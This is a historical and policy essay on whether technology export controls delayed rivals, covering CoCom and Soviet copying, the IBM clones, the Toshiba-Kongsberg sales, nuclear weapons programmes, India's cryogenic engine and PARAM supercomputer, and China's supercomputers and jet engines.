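Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton traces one figure, $30 billion, mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Toshiba's machines were also probably not the only ones to blame. Toshiba employees reported seeing a machine made by the French firm Forest Line already cutting propellers at the Leningrad yard. Toshiba had an interest in making this claim, but Norwegian police did find a wider trade. According to the Los Angeles Times'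 *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Some of these may have been less capable than the nine-axis model.

The French sales also help explain Toshiba's. Lind and Mastanduno report that the company had turned down earlier Soviet approaches and reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Because there was no trusted way to punish violators, each breach gave the next seller an excuse.

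### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union did not catch up, even with this much equipment and information coming in. Its experience with mainframe computers shows why copying kept it behind.

IBM began delivering its System/360 family of mainframes in 1965. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to base its main civilian computer line, later known as Ryad, on the IBM design, because a machine that worked like an IBM could run the many programs already written for IBM customers. But engineers first had to work out the design, reproduce it with Soviet and East European components, and equip factories to build it. Volume production began around 1972, when IBM was already shipping the next family, System/370. A second Ryad series, modelled on the 370, followed in the late 1970s, and IBM brought out another new family in 1979.

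The copy was therefore about seven years behind the original each time. The cost of such a lag depends on how fast the technology improves. If performance for a given price grows by a share g each year and the copy takes L years to reach production, the leader's current machine is better by a factor of

R = (1 + g)^L

If machines improve by 20 per cent a year, a copier seven years behind trails the leader by a factor of about 3.6. Shortening the copying time to five years would reduce the gap to a factor of 2.5. The copier improves at the same percentage rate as the leader but never catches up, because it cannot start on a machine until the leader has built it. To overtake, it would have to design its own machines, and by then its engineers may have little practice at that.

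Some parts of a computer were also harder to copy than others. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at at least three years in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The first commercial American supercomputer reached a customer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

Soviet chip makers copied just as closely. Their version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor even had a matching part number, the KR580IK80A. But the Pentagon expected newer chips to be much harder to copy. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the processing steps, which are not visible in the finished product.

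The Soviet Union often made poor use of the machines it had. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that many were idle and that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and stopping a line to install new equipment put the quota at risk. Galeev and Sastry found that Soviet organisations also bid against one another for the same foreign goods. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

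Weapons designers did better because they had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers. The Pentagon estimated that in the early 1980s more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. The Soviet Union could therefore absorb technology in one favoured sector, but it lacked a way to spread it to the rest of the economy, including the civilian suppliers that advanced weapons increasingly depended on.

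### Whether CoCom worked

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and sat on Bucy's task force, gave the most specific estimate in CoCom's favour. He wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He did not say how much of that lead was due to the controls, though his figure is often read as the delay they caused. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later claim that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s.

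The economist Philip Hanson, who studied the Soviet use of Western technology in detail, was more cautious, concluding that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But the CIA economist James Noren recalled in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" on the controls, because the United States often failed to get other countries to join them and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. The CIA's 1986 report on semiconductors called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the Soviet lag and put more of the blame on poor production and management.

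Galeev and Sastry, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, say of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they also describe weak enforcement and mixed results. The West kept its lead while CoCom was in force, but that alone cannot show that CoCom preserved it.

Lind and Mastanduno give the fullest case for pessimism about controls. They accept that controls plausibly frustrated and slowed Soviet efforts, but argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed and fell behind because its economy could not absorb it. They also note that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite being several years behind in technology. They argue that controls tend to weaken with age, as the list of banned goods grows, enforcement suffers, and allies become resentful. In the early 1980s, when Washington tried to stop European firms from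 supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the firms to ignore it.

CoCom may partly explain why the Soviet Union absorbed foreign technology poorly. Thieves and middlemen can deliver a machine, but they rarely bring the supplier's engineers, spare parts and years of instruction. By Bucy's ranking, CoCom had pushed Soviet buyers from the best ways of learning to some of the worst. But the chemical industry counts against this explanation. Soviet chemical plants bought Western equipment openly, with help from the suppliers, and Hanson found that they still depended on imports. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise.

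The controls still did the Soviet Union some harm. In 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* put the West five to ten years ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, it cited Pentagon estimates that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the denied technology. Soviet behaviour may be better evidence than either estimate. Moscow lobbied hard against the controls and spent heavily on getting round them, and it would have had little reason to do so if they were harmless. The evidence supports a real but modest delay, greatest where the Soviet Union needed many units or continuing support from the supplier, but it is not enough to put a figure in years on that delay.

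Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese firms are much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. If so, China will not be held back by the weakness that did most to keep the Soviet Union behind. That would make denial more valuable to the United States and leaks more damaging, because China could make better use of whatever gets through.

### Satellites without American parts, and chips for Russia

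CoCom's members made nearly all the advanced technology they were trying to deny, but the United States later restricted satellite exports without its allies. A defence law for 1999 placed American commercial satellites and their parts under the strict rules for weapons exports, mainly to keep the technology from China. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American components. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched Chinasat 6B, which a French-Italian company had built and marketed as free of controlled American parts.

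American satellite manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno, or from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, according to Merton. The two sources probably define the market differently. The controls cannot explain the whole loss, because European firms were already strong competitors. But the policy clearly gave customers a reason to avoid American suppliers, and it did not keep China from buying communications satellites.

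Russia's experience since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how hard it is to block goods that are small and widely traded. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and others restricted chip sales to Russia within days. Middlemen in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere soon supplied much of what Russia could no longer buy directly. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined Russian customs records from the invasion to the end of 2022 and found 3,292 chip shipments worth at least $100,000 each. About 70 per cent were listed as American companies' products, and three-quarters of those came from Hong Kong or mainland China. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's semiconductor imports rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022.

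Those totals are in dollars, and Russia was paying more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average, against 9 per cent for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. If the price of chips had already risen by 87 per cent in 2022, Russia's larger import bill that year would have bought about a quarter fewer chips than in 2021. The price and import figures cover different goods and years, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how spending on imports can rise while the quantity falls.

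Missiles and drones need relatively few chips, many of them ordinary commercial types, so an army can afford a high mark-up. A country that needs large numbers of the most advanced chips is in a harder position, although smugglers have also moved AI chips into China. Middlemen helped Russia's own processor designers even less, because those designers had relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips. When TSMC stopped serving them in 2022, they could not get access to its factories through traders in Hong Kong.

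## State programmes after a refusal: nuclear weapons, rockets and supercomputers

When a country can neither buy a technology nor smuggle in enough of it, the government may decide to build it at home. In the usual story, the government responds to the refusal by making the technology a national priority, gives one programme its money and best engineers, and succeeds some years later. Synthetic fuel and rubber plants had to supply whole economies, but nuclear weapons, rocket engines and supercomputers have one main customer, the state, which may want only a few and cares more about having them than about the price.

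More money can speed up a programme partly by letting engineers try several methods at once. Suppose a programme can afford to try three independent methods, each with a 40 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a programme that can afford only one. These figures assume that the goal is achievable. If experts see only an even chance that it is, the 78 per cent falls to 39. A successful demonstration abroad removes this doubt, so a follower can justify the spending more easily than the pioneer could. The follower still needs time and trained people, and its programme is most likely to stall over workshop skills that people learn through practice.

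If a programme began before the refusal, the refusal did not cause it, though it may have brought the programme more money or urgency. Checking the dates therefore helps to avoid crediting an embargo with work that engineers were already doing. The test is imperfect, because a government may start early if it expects a refusal.

### Nuclear weapons

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. The dates when they decided to build them are approximate, because most governments decided in secret and in stages.

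| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1941–42 | 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| Britain | January 1947 | 3 October 1952 |
| France | December 1954 | 13 February 1960 |
| China | January 1955 | 16 October 1964 |
| India | 1972 | 18 May 1974 |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | 28 May 1998 |
| North Korea | not known | 9 October 2006 |

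The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each took between four and ten years. India's two-year figure excludes nuclear work going back to the 1950s, and Pakistan could probably have tested in the 1980s but waited until India tested again. The table also leaves out countries whose programmes failed, such as Iraq and Libya, so it doesn't measure the odds of success. Cooperation as well as denial kept the list short. Gallagher and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow, despite their rivalry, both tried to keep the bomb from spreading, above all among their own allies, and judge such cooperation more stable and successful than the denial of conventional military technology.

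The Soviet nuclear weapons programme began in 1943, when the physicist Igor Kurchatov set up a laboratory in Moscow. After Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an all-out effort. The United States and Britain kept their methods secret, bought up rich uranium ore around the world and restricted exports of equipment for processing it.

American intelligence badly overestimated how long this would hold the Soviet Union back. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces the reasoning, which included a report that Soviet leaders had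 been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, about 14 months after the July 1948 estimate. The office had repeated its forecast five days earlier, and according to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, it did so again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

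Much of the error came from the analysts' confidence in the blockade. Pre-war surveys had found little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts believed that the export restrictions were working. Steury thinks this probably explains why their forecast slipped towards 1953. But Soviet mines in the Urals were producing lower-grade but usable ore. An informant also reported that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union about 30 tons a month of a purified metal that only a nuclear programme could use in such amounts. The United States produced three to five tons of it a year. Because the analysts assumed that the blockade was working, they dismissed this evidence and concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a programme of that size.

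Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, because the Soviet Union had help the Americans had lacked, including published information, spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. But the American timetable was a better guide than he allows. The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, and the Soviet Union took 32 months from its own first reactor, in December 1946. In June 1947 the analysts applied the American pace to the Soviet Union as a worst case and arrived at January 1950, only a few months after the actual test in August 1949. The Soviet Union then had a bomb but no good way to deliver it, since its Tu-4, a copy of an American bomber, could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight.

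Britain's case was different because the country that refused it was a close ally. British scientists had worked on a bomb since 1940 and joined the American project in 1943. In August 1946 the McMahon Act barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, so Britain lost access to work it had contributed to. Clement Attlee's government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. By late 1951 it had spent roughly £100 million, mostly without Parliament's knowledge.

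The programme had begun before the refusal, although that formal decision came after it. By the end of 1945 the government had decided to set up a research centre at Harwell and build a reactor to produce plutonium. The Act also came too late to deny Britain the most valuable knowledge. About two dozen British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and one of them, William Penney, led the British bomb team.

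Britain's success helped to end the refusal. Congress relaxed the Act for Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested much more powerful hydrogen bombs. But having the bomb did not keep Britain independent of the United States. The government cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and agreed in 1962 to buy American Polaris missiles.

Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in January 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised China extensive help, including a sample weapon. Moscow went back on that promise in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers in the summer of 1960. Chinese engineers had to finish the programme without them, but by then Soviet engineers had helped to plan the main nuclear plants and had delivered much of the equipment.

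China's government kept funding its nuclear weapons programme through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. When leaders argued in 1961 over whether the country could afford to continue, the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said China should build the bomb even if it had to pawn its trousers. In 1962 a special committee under the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, took control of the programme, with the power to order ministries, factories and the army to give it priority. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai put the cost up to the first test at 10.7 billion yuan, about $4 billion at the time. China tested its bomb four years after the Soviet advisers left, but it had no missile in service that could reach the mainland United States until around 1981.

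### India's cryogenic engine

India's space agency, ISRO, took nearly 20 years to build a cryogenic rocket engine that it had expected to buy. Such an engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other types. ISRO needed one for the upper stage of the GSLV, a new rocket meant to carry two-tonne communications satellites. The United States, Japan and France either refused to supply the technology or asked too much for it. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell ISRO two finished stages and the knowledge to make more, for 235 crore rupees (a crore is ten million).

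The deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among Western countries and Japan to limit the spread of missiles. In a 1992 statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the US government said that all the regime's partners had urged the two sides not to go ahead. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), S. Chandrashekhar, then at ISRO headquarters, had warned that sanctions were inevitable and that Moscow would not withstand American pressure, but he said "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me".

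The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos in May 1992. It also made Russia a better offer. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Washington agreed to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for the space station and to let Russia launch nine commercial satellites. Russia dropped the transfer of know-how in 1993 but still sold India seven finished stages.

ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, said that July that a GSLV with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years. The Hindu reports that his engineers were privately saying ten. The project began in April 1994 and followed the Russian design closely, but the engineers had to learn to work with new materials and methods. They took a long time to master vacuum brazing, which joins the metal parts of the thrust chamber. They first fired an engine on the ground in February 2000. According to a government answer in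 the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, the first flight of the Indian stage failed on 15 April 2010. *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine* (Clark, 2010) reports that later that year ISRO's head did not rule out asking Russia for more help. The stage first flew successfully on 5 January 2014.

This work began well before the refusal. ISRO set up a small cryogenics team in 1971 but closed it in 1974. In the mid-1970s it declined a French offer of engine technology for one crore rupees, about a thousandth of what France asked a decade later. A new study team recommended an Indian engine in 1983, and by 1988 engineers had tested a small version. The government approved a full Indian project in November 1990, two months before the Soviet contract. The agency repeatedly put its own engine aside because it hoped to save time by importing one.

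How long the refusal delayed India therefore depends on the comparison. ISRO had expected an imported design to take six years. Counting from January 1991, that meant finishing in 1997, so the refusal delayed that plan by 17 years. But ISRO had also estimated that developing an engine from scratch would take 15 years. If it had begun in earnest when the study team reported in 1983, it would have finished in 1998 at that pace, or in about 2003 at the pace it actually managed. Some ten years of the wait were due to ISRO's own indecision. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, counts Indian space technology as a case of denial turned into long-term advantage, but concedes that working largely alone delayed results and raised costs.

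The Russian stages let the GSLV fly while Indian engineers learned to build their own, but they were heavier and less efficient than promised, and the first flight in 2001 carried 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* describes an Indian stage as their replacement. That stage freed the agency from depending on Russia for this class of satellite, but it did not make India self-sufficient in launches. ISRO later built a larger rocket with a bigger cryogenic engine, but in November 2024 it still hired the American company SpaceX to launch a 4.7-tonne communications satellite.

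### Tiangong and BeiDou

The dates of China's space station and satellite navigation system do not support the simple account that China built them because it was excluded from foreign programmes. People who doubt that technology blockades work often cite both projects. Pearls and Irritations' *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* describes them as responses to exclusion, and says the exclusion achieved the opposite of what its supporters wanted.

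China approved a human spaceflight programme in September 1992, with a space station as its final goal. That was more than five years before the countries building the International Space Station signed their main agreement without China, in 1998, and almost 19 years before the US Congress restricted NASA from working with China directly, in 2011. Exclusion therefore did not give Chinese leaders the idea of a station, though it may have strengthened political support for the project and ruled out a cheaper, shared alternative.

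The Tiangong station's first module reached orbit in April 2021, and the third and last of the original design followed in late 2022. Tiangong is smaller than the International Space Station, not "larger" as the opinion piece claims. Its three modules weigh less than 70 tonnes in total, against more than 400 for the ISS, and it normally houses three people instead of seven. But it gives China a permanent base in orbit that no foreign government can bar it from using.

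China's BeiDou navigation system also predates the European rejection that supposedly produced it. Chinese engineers proposed satellite navigation in the 1980s, the government approved the first system in 1994, and two satellites were in orbit by the end of 2000. China joined Galileo, the European Union's equivalent, only in 2003. Over the next few years the Europeans shut Chinese partners out of Galileo's management and secure service, but by then China had approved a second, regional BeiDou system, in 2004.

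Galileo may still have affected how far China extended BeiDou. With a full share in Galileo, China would have had less reason to pay for its own global system, although its armed forces would hardly have relied on satellites under European control. The original BeiDou covered only China and its surroundings. A receiver had to send a signal through the satellites to a ground station to learn its position, which limited the number of users and could reveal where they were. By the end of 2012, the regional system had removed the need to transmit. Global service followed in July 2020, 26 years after BeiDou was first approved, and the system is still more accurate in Asia than elsewhere.

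### India's PARAM and the refused Cray

India's supercomputer is a better example of a refusal leading to a programme. In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP from the United States for weather forecasting, but Washington feared that India would also use it for weapons research. After a long delay Washington offered a smaller, single-processor model for $20 million, and the two governments signed the agreement in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The refusal was only partial, but the Indian government was unwilling to wait any longer. In 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to produce a supercomputer.

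Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* names the delays over the Cray as a major motive, along with confidence in Indian engineers. C-DAC had a budget of about $12 million and started almost from scratch, although a government aerospace laboratory had begun a smaller parallel computer in 1986. C-DAC's PARAM 8000 was ready in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget, after about 300 person-years of work.

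C-DAC could work this fast because PARAM linked up to 256 ordinary processors, which worked on parts of a problem at the same time. The Cray relied on a very fast custom-built processor, which C-DAC did not try to copy. The refusal stopped the government from buying the finished supercomputer it wanted, but C-DAC could still import the processors, the most difficult components to make, from the British company Inmos.

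Many weak processors are not a full substitute for one fast one, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for others. If n processors can share a fraction p of the work, the machine runs faster than a single processor by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 98 per cent of a program's work can be divided among 256 processors, it runs only about 42 times faster than on one. Patnaik reports that many programs did divide well on PARAM, but that the individual processors were underpowered. The machine had a theoretical peak of one gigaflop, a billion calculations a second, and achieved between a tenth and a fifth of that on real problems.

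This makes a popular comparison between India's PARAM and a Cray misleading. According to Auerbach's 1993 Washington Post report, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than a second Cray that India had agreed to buy. But that Cray used 11-year-old technology, and the best Crays were still far ahead of PARAM. India had given up on the $10 million purchase in December 1992, after a two-year argument in Washington about safeguards.

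PARAM's low price was an achievement, however. It cost about $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Indian scientists could also use it for any purpose, including nuclear research, while the rules on the weather service's Cray kept out engineers working on missiles and combat aircraft. A Cray manager complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. But Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. They disagreed because Cray had lost a customer, while Milhollin cared only about keeping the most powerful machines from India, which the policy had done for the time being.

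Scientists with a choice often preferred the Cray. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) found that PARAM's users had to adapt their programs to it. A former C-DAC engineer said that PARAM had given inexact and unstable results on a weather program, though by then he worked for Cray's owner, and C-DAC's director disputed his account. Stronger evidence is that India's main nuclear laboratory planned to buy a Cray once Washington relaxed its rules, even though it had built its own parallel computer. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation by a C-DAC director, lists four Crays among the country's five fastest machines. C-DAC's best machine was seventh and ran on Intel processors. The programme had given India a cheap computer and trained several hundred specialists, but it had not created an industry that could keep up with the frontier.

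### China's supercomputers and the Intel refusal

China had a much stronger computer industry when Washington stopped it buying Intel's best processors. Its Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran on Intel chips, and its operators planned to double its size in 2015 to a peak of 110 petaflops (110 million billion calculations a second), according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. Intel told The Register (2015) that the US Commerce Department informed the company in August 2014 that it needed an export licence, then rejected its application. In February 2015 the department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its restricted list, citing nuclear research.

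In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking at 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. It ran entirely on Chinese-designed ShenWei processors. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) dates the ShenWei line to 2006 at the latest, and a smaller supercomputer used an earlier version in 2011. The 16 months since the embargo were too short to design a new processor and build 40,960 of them into a supercomputer, although many people concluded that the embargo had backfired. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the embargo probably made no difference to TaihuLight's timetable.

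The refusal did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade. Feldman thought that an upgrade with Intel chips would probably have taken the machine past 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Its operators instead replaced the Intel accelerators with a Chinese design, and the upgraded machine did not enter the ranking until 2018. The Chinese government also increased its support for domestic hardware and software. Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking, sums up the new attitude in *International HPC Activities* as "Anything but from the US". It is fair to credit the refusal with this wider push, but not with TaihuLight.

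Older restrictions may still have contributed to the ShenWei line. CoCom had limited computer sales to China during the Cold War, so Chinese planners had good reason to expect another refusal long before 2015. If that is why they paid for ShenWei, American policy did help to cause it, but through a long record of restrictions rather than the decision about Intel.

TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan, about $280 million, and performed better on Linpack, the test used for the ranking, than on much other work. Linpack involves solving a large set of equations and mostly measures arithmetic speed. A second test, HPCG, is closer to many scientific programs because the processors spend much of their time fetching data from memory. TaihuLight had little memory for its size. In the June 2016 results from HPCG (2016), it reached 0.37 petaflops, 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak, behind the older,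 Intel-based Tianhe-2 at 0.58 petaflops.

Existing programs also ran badly on TaihuLight until specialists rewrote them. According to Dongarra, ten people worked on one atmospheric model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. But the machine was excellent for teams that could put in that effort. Dongarra concluded that it was not "just a stunt machine", and three of the six finalists for a leading supercomputing prize in 2016 had used it.

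Ten years later, China has largely overcome the memory problem. LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 and kept it in November with 2.198 exaflops, more than 23 times TaihuLight's score (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). It also leads on HPCG, with 22 petaflops against 17.41 for El Capitan, the best American machine (Ma, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, 2026). LineShine's HPCG score is 1 per cent of its Linpack score, about the same ratio as El Capitan's and more than twice TaihuLight's.

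The Shenzhen centre could not buy American graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in many supercomputers and AI data centres. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, describes how its engineers instead used a Chinese-designed general-purpose processor with 304 cores. First place in this ranking does not mean that China leads in compute for AI, because Linpack measures high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Many of the largest AI clusters are also not in the ranking.

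## Substitutes that failed or came late, and what the record can prove

A fair estimate of how long a technology blockade delays its target has to include substitutes that failed or came late. People who argue about blockades often mention China's supercomputers. They less often mention its fighter engines, the best of which are still not clearly in service after decades of work, and they rarely mention Libya's nuclear programme, which lasted 33 years without coming near a bomb.

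### Battleships, stealth fighters and the limits of copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that, for the most advanced weapons, the advantage of being a latecomer has shrunk greatly since 1900. In principle, a latecomer can skip research that others have paid for, avoid their dead ends and spend the savings on improvements. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness, and scholars of international relations have generally assumed that it applies to weapons.

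Their main explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may be incompatible, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 125,000 pairs for 500 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

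The skills needed have also become more specialised. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers used the same machine tools and methods to make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. A country with good civilian factories could therefore switch to weapons quickly. Civilian experience helps much less with a stealth aircraft, which can become visible to radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

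Much of this skill is tacit, and even the country that developed it can lose it. According to Gilli and Gilli, the United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because nearly everyone who knew the process had left. A 2017 study for the US Air Force found that just restarting production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion.

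Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany's navy had ignored intelligence about the new ship, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years because its steel and chemical industries already had many of the necessary skills. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones.

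China had far more help in copying the F-22. Its hackers got access to some 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, including stealth aircraft designs, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia had also licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and trained its workers. China began developing the J-20 in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017, but in 2019 it was still inferior to the F-22. It was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and its engines were too weak, although China had spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. At one point, the Chinese engines in its copy of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, while the Russian originals needed one every 400.

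Comparing three to five years with more than twenty exaggerates a real contrast, because the two figures start at different points. The follower's battleship entered service about three years after the leader's, and the follower's fighter 12 years after. Development also takes longer for everyone now. Britain built the Dreadnought in little more than a year, while the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty. China therefore took no longer than the pioneer, but copying saved it only money, not time. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though the prices they give ($100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 per cent.

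The political scientist Robert Farley largely accepted the argument for the most advanced systems. But in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) he pointed out that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough. If so, the controls may account for part of China's delay. Farley also thought Gilli and Gilli had neglected the arms trade. Their example of Soviet submarine propellers supports him. They argue that stolen American information was of little use because Soviet industry could not make milling machines that were accurate enough, but Toshiba and Kongsberg then sold the Soviet Union machines that were.

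Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that every part of a modern fighter has to be close to perfect. They wrote that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft such as the F-35. That standard is sensible for comparing aircraft, but an air force with hundreds of adequate fighters near its own coast may not need to meet it.

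### Chinese jet engines in 2026

China no longer depends on Russia for the J-20's engines, but its engines have not clearly matched the F-22's. Most production J-20s use the WS-10C, an improved version of an older Chinese engine. Its planned successor, the WS-15, is meant to let the aircraft cruise at supersonic speed without an afterburner, which adds thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. The WS-15 is also meant to produce 40,000 pounds of thrust, while the most powerful WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000.

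An official at China's state engine maker said in March 2023 that the WS-15 engine was ready for mass production (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*). Nearly three years later, in January 2026, the manufacturer of the J-20 stealth fighter released pictures of an upgraded J-20A that appeared to have WS-15s (Army Recognition, *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, 2026). But the J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 came from an operational unit and still had the older WS-10s (Newdick, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, 2026). Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the WS-10 good enough. The J-20 fleet is still growing quickly, whereas the United States stopped building F-22s in 2011.

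China has also been late to develop its own airliner engines, even though it could buy foreign ones for almost the whole period. Its C919 airliner, which has carried passengers since May 2023, uses the LEAP-1C, made by a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. According to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), a Chinese alternative, the CJ-1000A, has completed most of its certification tests and may be approved in 2027 or 2028. The manufacturer then has to test it on the C919, because a new engine counts as a major change to an approved aircraft.

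The United States suspended engine exports to China during a trade dispute in 2025 but later resumed them. The break was too short to explain why China's CJ-1000A engine is not ready. Foreign suppliers sold China finished engines, which let it put an airliner into service, but did not teach it how to design and make their most demanding parts. The machines that print circuits on advanced chips are hard to copy for much the same reasons.

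### Nuclear programmes that went nowhere

Countries found it harder to build nuclear weapons over time, and growing complexity cannot explain this, because the technology dates from the 1940s. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, lists 17 countries whose leaders clearly decided to get the bomb. All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Their times ranged from five years for South Africa to 29 for North Korea, whose failed test of 2006 Hymans does not count.

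These lists are unreliable because governments hide such work, but Hymans reports that other lists show the same trend. The trend is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 programmes, the probability that all seven early ones succeeded would be about 1 in 160.

Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, blames bad management. He argues that scientists and engineers do best when they control their own work, and that the early programmes were mostly in countries whose institutions kept politicians from interfering. Most later ones were in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a ruler can override officials and experts at will. The more such a ruler wants a bomb, the more likely he is to meddle. Mao's China might have failed for this reason, but the head of its programme, Nie Rongzhen, valued expertise above political loyalty.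 China tested a bomb three years ahead of its original target.

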